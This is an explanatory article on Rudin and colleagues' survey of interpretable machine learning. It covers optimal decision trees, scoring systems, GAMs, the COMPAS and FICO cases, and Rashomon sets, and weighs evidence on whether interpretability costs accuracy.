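# "Interpretable Machine Learning: Fundamental Principles and 10 Grand Challenges": the Survey by Cynthia Rudin and Colleagues

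## What does the survey say, and what does it count as an interpretable model?

Interpretable machine learning aims to produce predictive models that people can understand. A model is a formula that a computer fits to past cases. It takes in facts about a new case, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, and returns a prediction, such as the chance of a stroke. Fitting a model means searching for a formula with a low loss, a number that measures how badly the predictions fit the data. That search often produces a black box, a model too complicated for anyone to understand. Even a simple model counts as a black box if its owner keeps the formula secret. An interpretable model is one found under constraints that make its reasoning easier for people to follow, and these constraints depend on the field where the model will be used.

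In *Interpretable machine learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2022) set out five principles for the field and ten technical problems that hindered it. Cynthia Rudin directs the Interpretable Machine Learning Lab at Duke University. Her co-authors were Chaofan Chen, of the University of Maine, and Zhi Chen, Haiyang Huang, Lesia Semenova and Chudi Zhong, all then at Duke. They posted a preprint in March 2021 and a revision that July, and *Statistics Surveys* published the 85-page article in volume 16 in January 2022. They meant it as a starting point for statisticians and computer scientists new to the field. The survey is opinionated, and they think some of the existing literature gives guidance that could perpetuate bad practice.

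The survey's core argument goes back to Rudin (2018), *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2019. Rudin objected to the growing habit of fitting a black box for a decision about someone's health or liberty, then building a second model to explain the first. She wanted people to build models that don't need a second one to explain them. Her article ended with three algorithmic challenges: finding the best logical models (such as decision trees), finding the best point-scoring systems, and working out what interpretability means in particular fields such as computer vision. The survey expands this list to ten.

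### One formula for many kinds of model

Rudin and colleagues write the task of building an interpretable model as a single optimisation problem:

> minimise, over f in F: (1/n) Σᵢ Loss(f, zᵢ) + C · InterpretabilityPenalty(f)
>
> subject to InterpretabilityConstraint(f)

Here f is a candidate model and F is the family of models being considered, for instance all decision trees. A decision tree is a flow chart of questions that ends in leaves, each holding a prediction. The data contain n past cases, and zᵢ is the i-th case, usually the known facts about it paired with its outcome. The first term is the average loss over these cases. The penalty grows as the model becomes harder to follow, and could be the number of leaves in a tree, for instance. C is the weight given to the penalty. A constraint is a condition that the model must meet, for instance that predicted risk never falls as age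 rises.

Suppose the loss is the share of cases a tree gets wrong and C is 0.01 per leaf. A tree with five leaves and 20% errors scores 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25. A tree with nine leaves and 18% errors scores 0.27, which is worse, because an extra leaf raises the score unless it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Users can choose C by testing on data not used to fit the tree, or by deciding how much accuracy they would give up for a simpler model.

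The choice of penalty depends on the data. In tabular data, each column, such as age or number of past strokes, means something on its own, and sparsity (having few leaves in a decision tree or few terms in a formula) is usually part of what makes a model interpretable. In raw data such as images, sound or text, a single pixel or sound sample means little, and a model that used only a few pixels of a photograph would be no easier to understand. For images, the survey turns instead to neural networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of known pictures, or that keep information about each concept in a separate part of the network. Other possible constraints include laws of physics and experts' preferences among variables. Rudin and her colleagues do not try to give a complete list, and they grant that solving the optimization problem does not guarantee a model anyone would find interpretable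 enough to use.

They also acknowledge that building an interpretable model is often harder than fitting a black box. Searching for a model that meets the interpretability constraints can be very slow. An understandable model tends to reveal faults in the data, which someone then has to fix. It may also take several rounds of work with experts in the field to find the right definition of interpretability.

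### The five principles

In plain words, the principles are these:

1. An interpretable model obeys constraints, suited to its field, that make the model, its predictions or the data easier for people to understand.
2. Such a model does not necessarily create trust. It lets people decide whether to trust it, and they may decide against.
3. Nobody should assume that interpretability costs accuracy. It often improves accuracy, because people can find and repair the faults of a model they understand.
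4. Over the course of a project, builders should expect to revise both their measure of performance and their measure of interpretability.
5. For high-stakes decisions, people should use an interpretable model if possible, rather than a black box with an explanation attached.

The fourth principle comes from the authors' own practice. They build many models that satisfy the known constraints, ask domain experts to choose among them, and learn from the experts' reasons which constraint was missing. The third principle is the most disputed, and the fifth depends heavily on it, because if understandable models predicted much worse, a hospital would have to weigh being able to understand a model against saving lives. The authors support the third principle with experiments and with a mathematical argument that many data sets admit a large number of nearly equally good models, some of them simple.

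### The ten challenges

Most of the survey's length goes to the open problems, which run from the classical to what the authors call more exotic ones.

| No. | Challenge | What researchers need to do | Sub-problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sparse logical models | Find the best small decision tree or rule list, fast, on large data sets | 3 |
| 2 | Scoring systems | Find the best small whole-number points for a person to add up by hand | 2 |
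| 3 | Generalized additive models (GAMs) | Keep models that add up one curve per variable simple, and use them to find faults in data | 2 |
| 4 | Case-based reasoning | Extend models that compare new cases with known ones to video, and let experts correct them | 3 |
| 5 | Supervised disentanglement | Make each part of a neural network carry one concept that people have named | 4 |
| 6 | Unsupervised disentanglement | Do the same where nobody has named the concepts | 3 |
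| 7 | Dimension reduction | Draw data with many variables as a flat map that does not mislead | 3 |
| 8 | Physical and causal constraints | Train models that obey known laws, such as differential equations | 3 |
| 9 | The Rashomon set | Measure, display and choose among all models nearly as good as the best | 3 |
| 10 | Interpretable reinforcement learning | Find understandable rules of action for agents that learn by trial and error | 3 |

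Each challenge begins with a history of the problem, followed by numbered sub-problems (29 across all the challenges) and an imagined user who runs into them. In Challenge 4 the user is a doctor judging the risk of breast cancer from mammograms taken at different times. Sub-problem 4.1 is how a model could compare such sequences, which resemble video, and 4.2 is how the doctor could teach it which features are typical of cancer. Some of the training images carry written notes or patient numbers, and the model has learned to look for text. Sub-problem 4.3 is how to replace its reliance on text with something medically relevant without retraining it from scratch.

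### Explaining a black box is a different activity

The survey leaves out most of what is called explainable AI. That field mainly produces post-hoc explanations, in which a separate method accounts for a black box's output afterwards. Rudin argued that these explanations must be wrong in some cases, a more basic objection than the usual one that they sometimes are. An explanation that matched the black box everywhere could simply replace it. If the explanation agrees with the black box in 90% of cases, a user looking at a strange result cannot tell which of the two has failed and has to troubleshoot both.

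Explanations can also be accurate and still tell the user very little. A saliency map highlights the pixels of an image that a neural network used for its prediction. Rudin and colleagues illustrate the problem with estate agents pricing a house. A black-box agent gives only the price. A "saliency" agent adds that the price depends on the roof and the backyard, but doesn't explain how. An interpretable agent presents comparable properties, compares their roofs and backyards with those of the house, and works through the calculation. Rudin's earlier article gives a real example, in which the saliency maps of a dog photograph for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked essentially the same.

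Recent evidence strengthens the case for post-hoc explanation. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) describes a test that turns explanations into predictors and scores them on the original task by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. On the data sets used, a predictor built from SHAP, a popular method that credits each variable with a share of the prediction, scored 0.895, almost as high as an interpretable model, a GAM, at 0.900. The black box scored 0.917. These results do not answer Rudin's complaint about faithfulness, since a predictor can do well on the task without reproducing how the black box reached its answers.

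### The case of COMPAS

The survey's main example of the problems with black boxes is COMPAS, a score that estimates whether a person will commit more crimes. Courts across the United States use it in decisions about bail, parole and sentencing. Its formula is a trade secret. Rudin pointed out that experts designed the score by hand and that, judging by its documentation, it would count as interpretable if the company published the formula.

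COMPAS can require more than 130 inputs, all typed in by people. Rudin calculated that if they mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all questionnaires will contain an error. For exactly 130 independent entries the figure is about 73%; for a model with five inputs it would be about 5%. Press reports cited in the survey suggest that such errors may have added years to people's prison time. The score also doesn't account for how serious the current crime is, so judges have to consider that themselves, without knowing how much weight the formula gives to anything else. According to the survey, this complexity has no benefit, since a very short set of rules about age and past offences appears to predict about as well.

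In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS of bias against black defendants. By Rudin's account, the reporters approximated the score with a linear model, found that the model depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS did too. She and her colleagues reject this inference. COMPAS does not seem to be linear, and age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a linear approximation can depend on race even when the real formula does not. ProPublica's model is therefore an example of a misleading post-hoc explanation.

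ProPublica's second argument does not depend on how the score works, so the objection to the linear model does not affect it. Its reporters compared error rates and found that black defendants who did not reoffend had received higher-risk ratings nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not. Rudin and colleagues think the bias is not what ProPublica claimed, but they call the score's dependence on race unclear. Publishing the formula would show whether race enters the calculation, but not whether unequal error rates are acceptable.

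### Where a black box will do

Rudin and colleagues do not require every model to be interpretable. They exempt models for low-stakes decisions, such as advertising, and for decisions that a person can check or correct afterwards, such as tracing the chambers of the heart on a scan. They also exempt models that are fully reliable and whose explanations would be trivial, such as "there is no lesion in this mammogram", though few medical models could be that reliable. They do not exempt self-driving cars, however reliable they become, because people will need to know why a crash happened.

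Rudin's position has hardly changed since. In an interview for AIhub's *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), she again accepted black boxes where mistakes matter little or where people can fix the output. She added that nobody yet knows what interpretability would mean for large language models.

### A definition without a common measure

If the definition of interpretability changes from field to field, so that sparsity counts for medical records and visual comparison for photographs, then no common scale ranks models by interpretability, and builders could pick whichever constraint their favourite model satisfies. Rudin and colleagues reply that measures of performance vary just as much. They name a dozen, from accuracy and precision to mean time to failure, and argue that trying to list every performance measure or every interpretability constraint would be futile.

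That is a fair answer to anyone who demands a single number, but a weaker one to the worry about arbitrary choice. A measure of predictive performance compares predictions with outcomes, which the builder does not control, whereas a count of leaves describes only the model and leaves open whether any reader understands it. Rudin and colleagues partly concede this by remarking that people might find a very sparse loan model unacceptable because it ignores most of an applicant's credit history. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, went further and argued that users' behaviour, not modellers' intuition, should define what is interpretable.

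The survey mostly leaves out research of that kind. It does not cover human-computer interaction, the difficulties of deployment, or how fairness and robustness relate to interpretability. A closing list of other topics it omits includes how to convey uncertainty, how to prepare data without spoiling interpretability, and what explanations the law requires. (On the law, it repeats Rudin's proposal that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives without proving that no interpretable model is similarly accurate.) Experiments with users get one sentence, which mentions "interesting and sometimes nonintuitive results".

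### What people do with a transparent model

The results cast doubt on the idea that transparency helps people catch a model's mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four pre-registered experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. In the first, with 1,250 participants, four groups saw a model that used either two or eight facts about the apartment and was presented either with its coefficients or as a black box. A fifth group had no model. The predictions were the same in all four versions, so any difference in behaviour between those four groups had to come from the presentation.

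People who saw the transparent two-variable model were better at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than others followed those of the eight-variable black box. On ordinary apartments, everyone would have done better to accept the model's figure. One invented apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. Surprisingly, people who could see the coefficients corrected this error less than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

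The researchers suspected that the numbers on the screen distracted people from the odd apartment. In a third experiment, where 1,000 participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw any model, the disadvantage of transparency disappeared. It returned in the fourth, with 800 participants, but a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms removed it. So the harm seems to depend on how and when people see the model, both of which a designer can change. The experiments covered only laypeople, one task and one kind of model. The researchers had found the model's weakness by reading its coefficients, the sort of troubleshooting that Rudin and her colleagues have in mind. Transparency therefore helped the people who studied the model at leisure, but not those who had to use it case by case.

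Later studies have not found a large benefit for users either. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) asked 280 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals and showed about half of them the curves of a GAM. Among the 180 who had to choose whether to rely on the model, 63.9% of those who saw the curves relied on it, compared with 60.2% of those who did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Letting people adjust the model's prediction by up to 50 bicycles raised reliance much more, from 51.1% to 73.9%. Average errors were slightly lower with the curves (108.8 bicycles against 115.9), but the researchers estimated that they would have needed 1,289 participants to detect an effect this small reliably. They did not test whether people noticed particular mistakes.

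Two newer experiments come closer to that question. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) reports on models that first identify named concepts and then predict from them, which lets users step in and change a concept. Laypeople stepped in more often when the model was inaccurate, which suggests that they noticed something was wrong. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) gave 42 people a transparent model of bicycle rentals. The researchers had deliberately trained it on too little data, so it made errors such as predicting more riders in high winds. The participants' predictions were off by an average of 99.31 bicycles, compared with 120.56 for the model. Yet when asked where the model went wrong, they picked the right range only about a third of the time, compared with one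 in six for guessing. They may have relied on common sense about cycling as much as on the model's curves. The experiment cannot separate the two because no group worked with a black box, but the researchers plan to add such a group to their full study.

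## Can a computer find the best simple model for a table of data?

A computer can now usually find the best small decision tree for a table of data. Challenges 1 to 3 cover logical models, scoring systems and generalized additive models (GAMs), all for tabular data. Fitting a simple model of any of these kinds is quick, but finding the best one and knowing that it is the best is much harder.

Logical models make predictions using statements built from "if", "and" and "or". Besides trees, they include rule lists, in which the first rule that applies gives the prediction, and rule sets, which predict "yes" if any rule applies. Rudin and colleagues recommend logical models for categorical data with complicated interactions, such as a risk that depends on the combination of sex, blood pressure and past strokes. Turning each path through a tree into a rule produces an equivalent rule list, so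 searching for a tree is much the same problem as searching for a list.

### The gap that greedy methods leave

Most people still grow trees with greedy methods such as CART, which dates from 1984. CART tries every question on the whole data set and keeps the one that best separates the outcomes. It then does the same within each of the two resulting groups, and so on down the tree. Afterwards it prunes branches that contribute little, but it never goes back to replace a bad question near the top.

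The best first question may look useless by itself. Suppose people fall ill if they take exactly one of two drugs, and half of them take each drug, independently of the other. Asking about either drug alone leaves two groups with half the people ill in each, so a greedy method would score either question as useless. Asking about both drugs would predict every case correctly. In *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025) proved that on some data sets the greedy tree is barely better than a coin toss, while a tree from a more thorough search is nearly perfect.

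Real data are rarely so extreme, but a user of CART can't tell how far its tree falls short of the best one. If a tree predicts badly, perhaps no tree of that size would do well, or perhaps CART missed a good one. In the survey's example from Monk 2, a classic test data set, CART's tree has 16 leaves and gets 75.74% of the training cases and 69.44% of the cases held back for testing right. GOSDT, an optimal method that Rudin's group published in 2020, found a nine-leaf tree that gets 81.07% and 73.15% right.

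GOSDT minimises the error rate plus C per leaf, the same kind of score as in the earlier example. With C again at 0.01, the CART tree scores 0.2426 + 0.16 = 0.4026 on the training data, and the GOSDT tree scores 0.1893 + 0.09 = 0.2793. The CART tree has both more errors and more leaves, so it would have the worse score at any value of C.

### How to search without looking at every tree

A computer can't check every possible tree one by one. With only 20 yes/no variables, there are about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ trees of depth four (at most four questions from top to bottom), according to a count cited in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026). GOSDT and similar methods instead use branch and bound, which rules out large families of trees at once.

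Suppose the search has already found a tree that scores 0.25, and it now considers all trees that first split the patients by whether they are over 60. A tree's score is the sum of what its two branches add in errors and leaves. For each branch, the algorithm keeps a lower bound on that contribution. If the two bounds are 0.18 and 0.09, no tree that begins with this split can score less than 0.27, so the algorithm drops all these trees without building any of them. This step cannot lose the best tree, because a branch's true contribution is never less than its bound.

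The first bounds are crude. Every branch has at least one leaf, so it adds at least C to the score, or at least 2C if it contains another question. Even these bounds can end part of the search. If a single leaf would get 0.8% of all patients wrong and C is 0.01, another question would add 0.01 to the score and reduce the error by at most 0.008, so the branch should stop there. Elsewhere, the algorithm solves smaller groups first and uses the results to tighten the bounds higher up. It also stores the solution for each group, since "over 60, then diabetic" and "diabetic, then over 60" lead to the same patients. When the lower bound for the whole data set meets the score of the best tree found so far, the search ends, and the algorithm has proved that no tree of the permitted depth is better.

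In 2021, finding the best decision tree took about ten minutes for data with thousands of cases and tens of yes/no variables, if the user asked for a sparse enough tree. The time often grew exponentially with the number of variables. The survey's sub-problem 1.1 was to speed up the search, with the "lofty goal" of matching CART's speed.

### SPLIT: careful at the top, greedy at the bottom

The work that most directly addresses that goal comes from Rudin's own group. Babbar and colleagues studied large collections of near-optimal trees for six data sets and found that the questions near the leaves matched a greedy method's choices more often than those near the top. Mistakes near the top also do more damage. Their algorithm, SPLIT, therefore runs a full branch-and-bound search over only the first few levels, scoring each candidate top as if a greedy method would complete the tree. After choosing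 a top, it replaces the greedy branches with optimal ones.

In theory, for trees of depth five, the search works best when it covers the first two levels, and the saving over a full search grows roughly with the square of the number of variables. On a data set of 17,379 hourly records of bicycle rentals, which the researchers had converted into 99 yes/no variables, SPLIT took about 10 seconds and GOSDT about 1,000. A variant called LicketySPLIT looks only one level ahead to choose a question, then repeats the process in each branch. It took about one second in most cases.

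The loss in quality was small. In tests with about 20 to 25 yes/no variables per data set, even LicketySPLIT's trees scored within roughly 0.001 of the best possible objective value. SPLIT has no advantage when the user wants an extremely small tree, because GOSDT also finishes in about a second. SPLIT also doesn't prove that no better tree exists, so anyone who needs that proof still has to run an optimal method.

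### Ages, weights and other continuous variables

GOSDT and SPLIT accept only yes/no variables, so someone must first convert numbers such as age into questions like "over 50?". Allowing every possible cut-off keeps the search exact but makes it enormous. In one data set on dried beans, 16 measurements become 211,343 yes/no variables. The search is manageable with only a few cut-offs, but they may not include the best one. Handling numerical variables is the survey's sub-problem 1.2.

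*Optimal Classification Trees for Continuous Feature Data Using Dynamic Programming with Branch-and-Bound* (Brita, van der Linden and Demirović, 2025) avoids the conversion. Its algorithm, ConTree, sorts the cases by each variable and uses the order to skip cut-offs. Suppose it has found the best tree that splits at age 60, and this tree makes 12 more errors than the best tree so far. Moving the cut-off past one patient switches that patient to the other group, which can save at most one error. A cut-off within 12 patients of the first therefore cannot beat the best tree so far, so ConTree skips all of these cut-offs.

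For each of 16 data sets, ConTree found the best tree of depth three in at most 136 seconds. The previous best method was on average 63 times slower and did not finish one data set within four hours. ConTree finished 12 of the 16 within four hours at depth four, and only eight at depth five. Users can save time by accepting a tree that is provably within one percentage point of the best possible training accuracy. With this allowance, ConTree finished all but one of the data sets within the time limit at depth four.

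ConTree optimizes the left side of a tree before it starts on the right, so a user who stops it early may get a lopsided tree that is worse than a greedy one. In *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features*, Kiossou, Schaus and Nijssen (2026) start from the greedy tree instead and gradually allow more departures from it. Their method gives better trees under a time limit on medium-sized data at depths four and five, and will still find the best tree if left to run. They describe exact search on continuous variables as practical only to a depth of three or four.

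### How much better are the best trees?

A tree that is optimal on past cases is not necessarily better on new ones. Brita and colleagues tested trees of depth three on unseen data and found ConTree's 4.7 percentage points more accurate than CART's on average, but the gain varied widely. It was 30 points on one image data set and under one point on half of the 16 data sets, and the two methods tied at 93.2% on a data set of rice grains. The four largest gains all came on data with seven or more possible outcomes. A tree of depth three has at most eight leaves, so on such data a greedy method needs to make good use of every one.

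Allowing every cut-off mattered much less. Optimal trees that could choose from only ten cut-offs per variable were 0.7 points less accurate than ConTree's. A rough conversion to yes/no variables will probably be good enough for most users.

The largest comparison is *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (2024), by van der Linden, Vos and colleagues at Delft University of Technology. They are independent of Rudin's group, though they too write optimal-tree software. They tested optimal and greedy trees on 109 data sets with two possible outcomes each, giving both methods the same yes/no variables and tuning the size of both kinds of tree on held-out data. On unseen cases, optimal trees were more accurate than greedy ones by 1.3 percentage points at depth three, 1.6 at depth four and 1.7 at depth five.

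When they removed CART's depth limit, it was very slightly more accurate than optimal trees of depth five, but its trees were about five times as large. This explains much of the disagreement in earlier studies. Researchers who limited both methods to the same depth tended to find optimal trees more accurate, while those who let CART grow freely often found the opposite. The benefit of optimisation is thus mainly a smaller tree for the same accuracy, which matters mainly when a person has to read the tree.

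CART still did worse than optimal trees when it had more data. In a simulation where the true rule was a tree with eight leaves, CART limited to the true depth levelled off at 98% accuracy, however many cases it had. Without the limit, it reached 100% but used 11 leaves. On real electricity-market data with ten thousand training cases, CART needed more than a hundred leaves to match an optimal tree with eight.

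Van der Linden and colleagues also tested an old worry that a thorough search will fit the noise in the data. Untuned optimal trees did overfit small data sets, but after the researchers tuned tree size, optimal methods handled noise better than greedy ones. The study also shows how much faster the search has become since the survey. On simulated data, finding an optimal tree of depth four took minutes for 100,000 cases with 250 yes/no variables, or for a million cases with 150. With 300 variables and 100,000 cases, it took more than two hours.

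Sub-problem 1.3 is to build trees that respect users' constraints, such as requiring the first questions to pick out the most urgent patients. Greedy methods handle constraints badly because they never evaluate the whole tree. Optimal methods can include a fairness rule, or a higher penalty for missing a disease, in the objective. Each new kind of constraint may still need its own algorithm, and some constraints slow the search. Another approach, which Heile and colleagues have made much faster, is to list all the good trees and pick one that meets the constraint.

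### Scoring systems: why rounding fails

Doctors often need a model that works without a computer, and a scoring system provides one. The survey reproduces an example for obstructive sleep apnea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep:

| Fact about the patient | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 60 or over | 4 |
| Hypertension | 4 |
| Body mass index 30 or over | 2 |
| Body mass index 40 or over | 2 more |
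| Female | −6 |

A patient who scores more than 1 should go for a diagnostic test. A woman of 62 with hypertension and a body mass index of 32 scores 4 + 4 + 2 − 6 = 4, so she should go. Without hypertension, she would score 0 and would not need to go. A patient can answer such "what if" questions in seconds, which would be harder with points like 41.1 and −61.8.

People have built scores like this since the 1920s, usually by combining expert opinion with rough calculation. A score can also be built from data by fitting a logistic regression, a standard model that multiplies each fact by a coefficient and converts the total into a probability. Rounding the coefficients then gives the points, but this obvious method can discard useful information. Rudin and colleagues give the example of a model whose coefficients are 5.3, 6.1, 0.31, 0.30, 0.25, 0.25, 0.24 and so on down to 0.05. Rounding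 turns the first two into 5 and 6 and all the rest into zeros. For a patient with all five of the small factors listed, this takes 1.35 off the total, so the rounded model understates the odds of disease nearly fourfold.

The usual way to get a sparse model makes this worse, because penalising large coefficients strongly enough to reduce most of them to zero also distorts the rest. Rounding also doesn't account for users' conditions, such as a limit on false alarms.

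RiskSLIM, which Berk Ustun and Rudin published in 2019, searches for whole-number points from the start. It minimises the logistic loss plus C times the number of facts used. Standard software for whole-number problems can't handle this loss directly, because the loss is curved and the software works with straight lines and flat surfaces. RiskSLIM begins with a rough flat-sided approximation that never exceeds the true loss, so it provides the lower bound that branch and bound needs. The software looks for the best whole-number points under the approximation, RiskSLIM adds another flat piece that touches the true loss at those points, and the search continues. RiskSLIM also rounds coefficients one at a time, choosing the direction that worsens the solution least, and then adjusts the points one by one. This gives it good solutions early, so it can discard more of the search.

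RiskSLIM produced a score called 2HELPS2B, which estimates the risk of seizures in critically ill patients. Intensive care units use it in deciding on treatment. Their use of it is good evidence that doctors will accept an optimised score, though it doesn't show that patients do better than they would with another score.

In 2021 RiskSLIM could take up to an hour for thousands of cases and tens of variables. This is a nuisance when a doctor wants to change a condition and try again, and sub-problem 2.1 is to find a faster method. FasterRisk, which Rudin's group released in 2022, doesn't use the whole-number software. It finds a collection of sparse models with decimal coefficients and tries several multipliers on each before rounding, so that small coefficients can avoid being rounded to zero. It returns several scores to choose from within minutes, but doesn't prove that they are the best.

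Sub-problem 2.2 involves people as much as algorithms, because experts often discover their requirements only while the model is being developed, as in the fourth principle. In the survey's hypothetical example, a physician with 70 variables gets a model that uses just one of them, and only then realises that the model should depend on age. Faster methods make such revisions easier, but the physician still has to decide which conditions are worth imposing.

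### Generalized additive models and the asthma patients

A scoring system that treats everyone over 60 alike throws away information. A GAM replaces the points with a curve for each variable:

> g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, β₀ is a starting value, and each f is a curve that shows how much one variable adds or subtracts. The function g converts the expected outcome to a scale on which these amounts can be added. For a yes/no outcome, g is usually the logarithm of the odds. Suppose a model of diabetes starts at −2, and a patient's age adds 0.8 and blood glucose adds 1.5. The total is 0.3, which corresponds to a probability of about 57%. If every curve consists of a few steps with whole-number heights, the GAM is a scoring system.

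GAMs suit large sets of medical records with many continuous variables, since a doctor can look at each variable's curve separately. They can also include a few pairs of variables that act together, which users can view as heat maps. They are less suitable when three or more variables interact, and Rudin and colleagues prefer trees for those cases.

The best-known use of a GAM to find a fault in data is a 2015 study by Rich Caruana and colleagues. In their records, pneumonia patients who also had asthma did better than those who did not. Asthma does not protect people from pneumonia. Doctors probably knew these patients were at greater risk and gave them better care, which lowered the number of deaths. If a hospital used predictions based on these records to decide who needed treatment, it might withhold the care that had produced the good results.

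A black box could learn the same pattern from these records without anyone noticing. In a GAM, the effect of asthma has its own term, so a doctor can see it and object. But the curve doesn't show why it has its shape. Caruana's team needed medical knowledge to recognise the pattern as absurd, and a reader could easily miss a misleading pattern that looked plausible. Sub-problem 3.2 is whether GAMs could help to identify missing causes of this kind or to reconcile records from different hospital systems, tasks that experts still have to do.

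Keeping a GAM simple is sub-problem 3.1. A reader can follow five curves but not 200, and jagged curves are hard to interpret. Boosting, one of the most accurate ways to fit a GAM, repeatedly adds small corrections for one variable at a time, so it tends to bring in more and more variables. Penalties can remove variables, but they cause the same distortion as in scoring systems. They can also smooth the curves, but smoothing may hide real patterns, such as the jump in mortality that researchers have found at around retirement age. A better model might combine a smooth rise with a single step at retirement, but in 2021 people still had to design such combinations by hand. Heile and colleagues describe a newer option, which generates many near-best GAMs with little computation by sampling around the best set of coefficients. A user can then look among them for simpler or smoother curves.

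Of the seven sub-problems, researchers have made most progress on those that ask for speed:

| Sub-problem | Progress |
|---|---|
| 1.1 Faster optimal trees | Largely solved to depth four with up to about 150 to 250 yes/no variables; near-optimal trees are available beyond that |
| 1.2 Continuous variables in trees | Largely solved to depth three; depth four can take hours |
| 1.3 Constraints on trees | Partly solved, for particular kinds of constraint |
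| 2.1 Faster scoring systems | Largely solved for users who don't need a proof that the score is the best |
| 2.2 Finding out what experts want from a score | Open |
| 3.1 Simple, sparse GAMs | Partly solved; choosing between a smooth curve and a jump still takes judgement |
| 3.2 Using GAMs to find faults in data | Open; GAMs expose odd patterns, but people have to explain them |

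## Does an interpretable model have to be less accurate?

On many tables of noisy data, an interpretable model can predict about as well as a black box. Researchers disagree about whether this holds more generally. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, who write about medical AI, note that several authors expect interpretability to reduce accuracy. Rudin and colleagues reject that assumption in their third principle, which rests on two claims that need different kinds of evidence. The first is that, in practice, understanding a model lets people make repairs that raise its accuracy. The second is that interpretable models do not generally lose accuracy even on fixed data sets, which nobody repairs.

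Rudin and colleagues concede that sparsity almost always reduces accuracy somewhat, especially in extremely small models. Their principle is about interpretability in a broader sense than sparsity, which makes it hard to refute. If a tree with five leaves predicts badly, a defender can allow more leaves or switch to a GAM, and still call the result interpretable.

### Repairing the data: the New York power grid

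The best-known example supporting the claim about practice is a project Rudin worked on from 2007. Con Edison, New York's power company, wanted to know which manholes were likely to catch fire or explode. Its records included trouble tickets typed by dispatchers and cable data going back to the 1880s. Rudin (2025) recalls in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that more complex methods such as boosting never improved on logistic regression. The power engineers could read the logistic models, and their comments helped the team correct the data and refine the problem.

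In *Machine Learning for the New York City Power Grid* (2012), Rudin, Waltz and colleagues ranked the 27,212 manholes in the Bronx by risk without using any data from 2009, then checked the ranking against that year's events. The riskiest tenth contained 8 of the 18 manholes that had a serious event, where a random tenth would contain about two. The team found that processing the data better often improved accuracy much more than changing the algorithm did. For example, a ticket's free text indicated how serious an event was much more reliably than its official trouble code.

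Rudin told the story more strongly in a 2026 interview with AIhub, calling her first attempt with a black box "a disaster" and saying that the simple models became much more accurate than the black boxes once engineers had helped troubleshoot. The case is good evidence that readable models help people repair data. It is weaker evidence that the final model has to be simple, because anyone could also fit a black box to the repaired data. Rudin recalls that complex methods never helped, which suggests that a black box would have been no more accurate in New York, but the reason would then be the noise in the data and not the repairs.

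Poor data can also make a black box look more accurate than it is. Rudin and colleagues cite a critique of models that select embryos for in vitro fertilisation, in which one reported AUC was too high because the sample included many obvious cases. People who can't inspect a model have to judge it mostly by such figures.

### Fixed data: the FICO competition

For fixed data sets, Rudin's favourite example is a public competition held by FICO, a credit-scoring company. Competitors had to use people's credit histories to predict who would default on a loan. According to *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026), a report by the professional society INFORMS on a keynote by Rudin, competitors were told to build a black box and then explain it. FICO's own announcement describes the task more neutrally, as building models that are both highly accurate and explainable.

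The Duke team chose to enter an interpretable model instead of a black box. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018) describes the entry, which combines several small models, each covering one aspect of a person's credit, such as past defaults. In slides published by the Philadelphia Fed, Rudin reported 73.8% accuracy and an AUC of 0.806 for this model, compared with 73% and 0.80 for the best black boxes. Her group later built scoring systems for the same data that fit on a single slide and, by her account, performed as well as the black boxes.

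This result is a tie, which is all the claim requires. The data suited the interpretable model, however. As the Duke team pointed out, each of the 23 variables already meant something, so an algorithm did not have to work out a useful representation, and most algorithms perform almost equally well on such data. FICO chose winners from IBM, Duke and New York University, and gave its top score to the team whose explanations were most useful to a data scientist, taking into account how long they took to go through. The lesson FICO drew, which differed from Rudin's, was that complex algorithms can be explainable.

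As further evidence, Rudin and colleagues cite a 2019 systematic review by Christodoulou and colleagues, which found no benefit from machine learning over logistic regression in clinical prediction models.

### The Rashomon set and its size

Why should such different models predict equally well? In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman observed that many data sets admit a multitude of different models with about the same error. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The Rashomon set makes the idea precise:

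> R(F, f*, ε) = { f in F such that Loss(f) ≤ Loss(f*) + ε }

Here F is a family of models, f* is a reference model (usually the best one in F), and ε is a small margin. Models count as "equally good" if their loss is no more than ε above that of f*. If the best tree has a loss of 0.25 and ε is 0.01, the set contains every tree with a loss of at most 0.26. Rudin and colleagues advise choosing a margin too small to matter in practice. Whether it matters is a judgement about the application. Among 10,000 patients, for example, a 0.01 increase in the error rate means 100 more mistakes.

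Sub-problem 9.1 is how to measure the size of the Rashomon set, and a small example shows why this is difficult. It has ten past cases and one variable, x, between 0 and 1. Each model predicts "yes" if x is at or below some cut-off, and belongs to the Rashomon set if it makes at most two mistakes. The cut-offs that qualify cover 0.4 of the line from 0 to 1, so the Rashomon ratio is 0.4. But all the cut-offs between two neighbouring cases give the same predictions, so ten cases allow only 11 different patterns of predictions. Three of these qualify, so the "pattern Rashomon ratio" is 3/11, or about 0.27.

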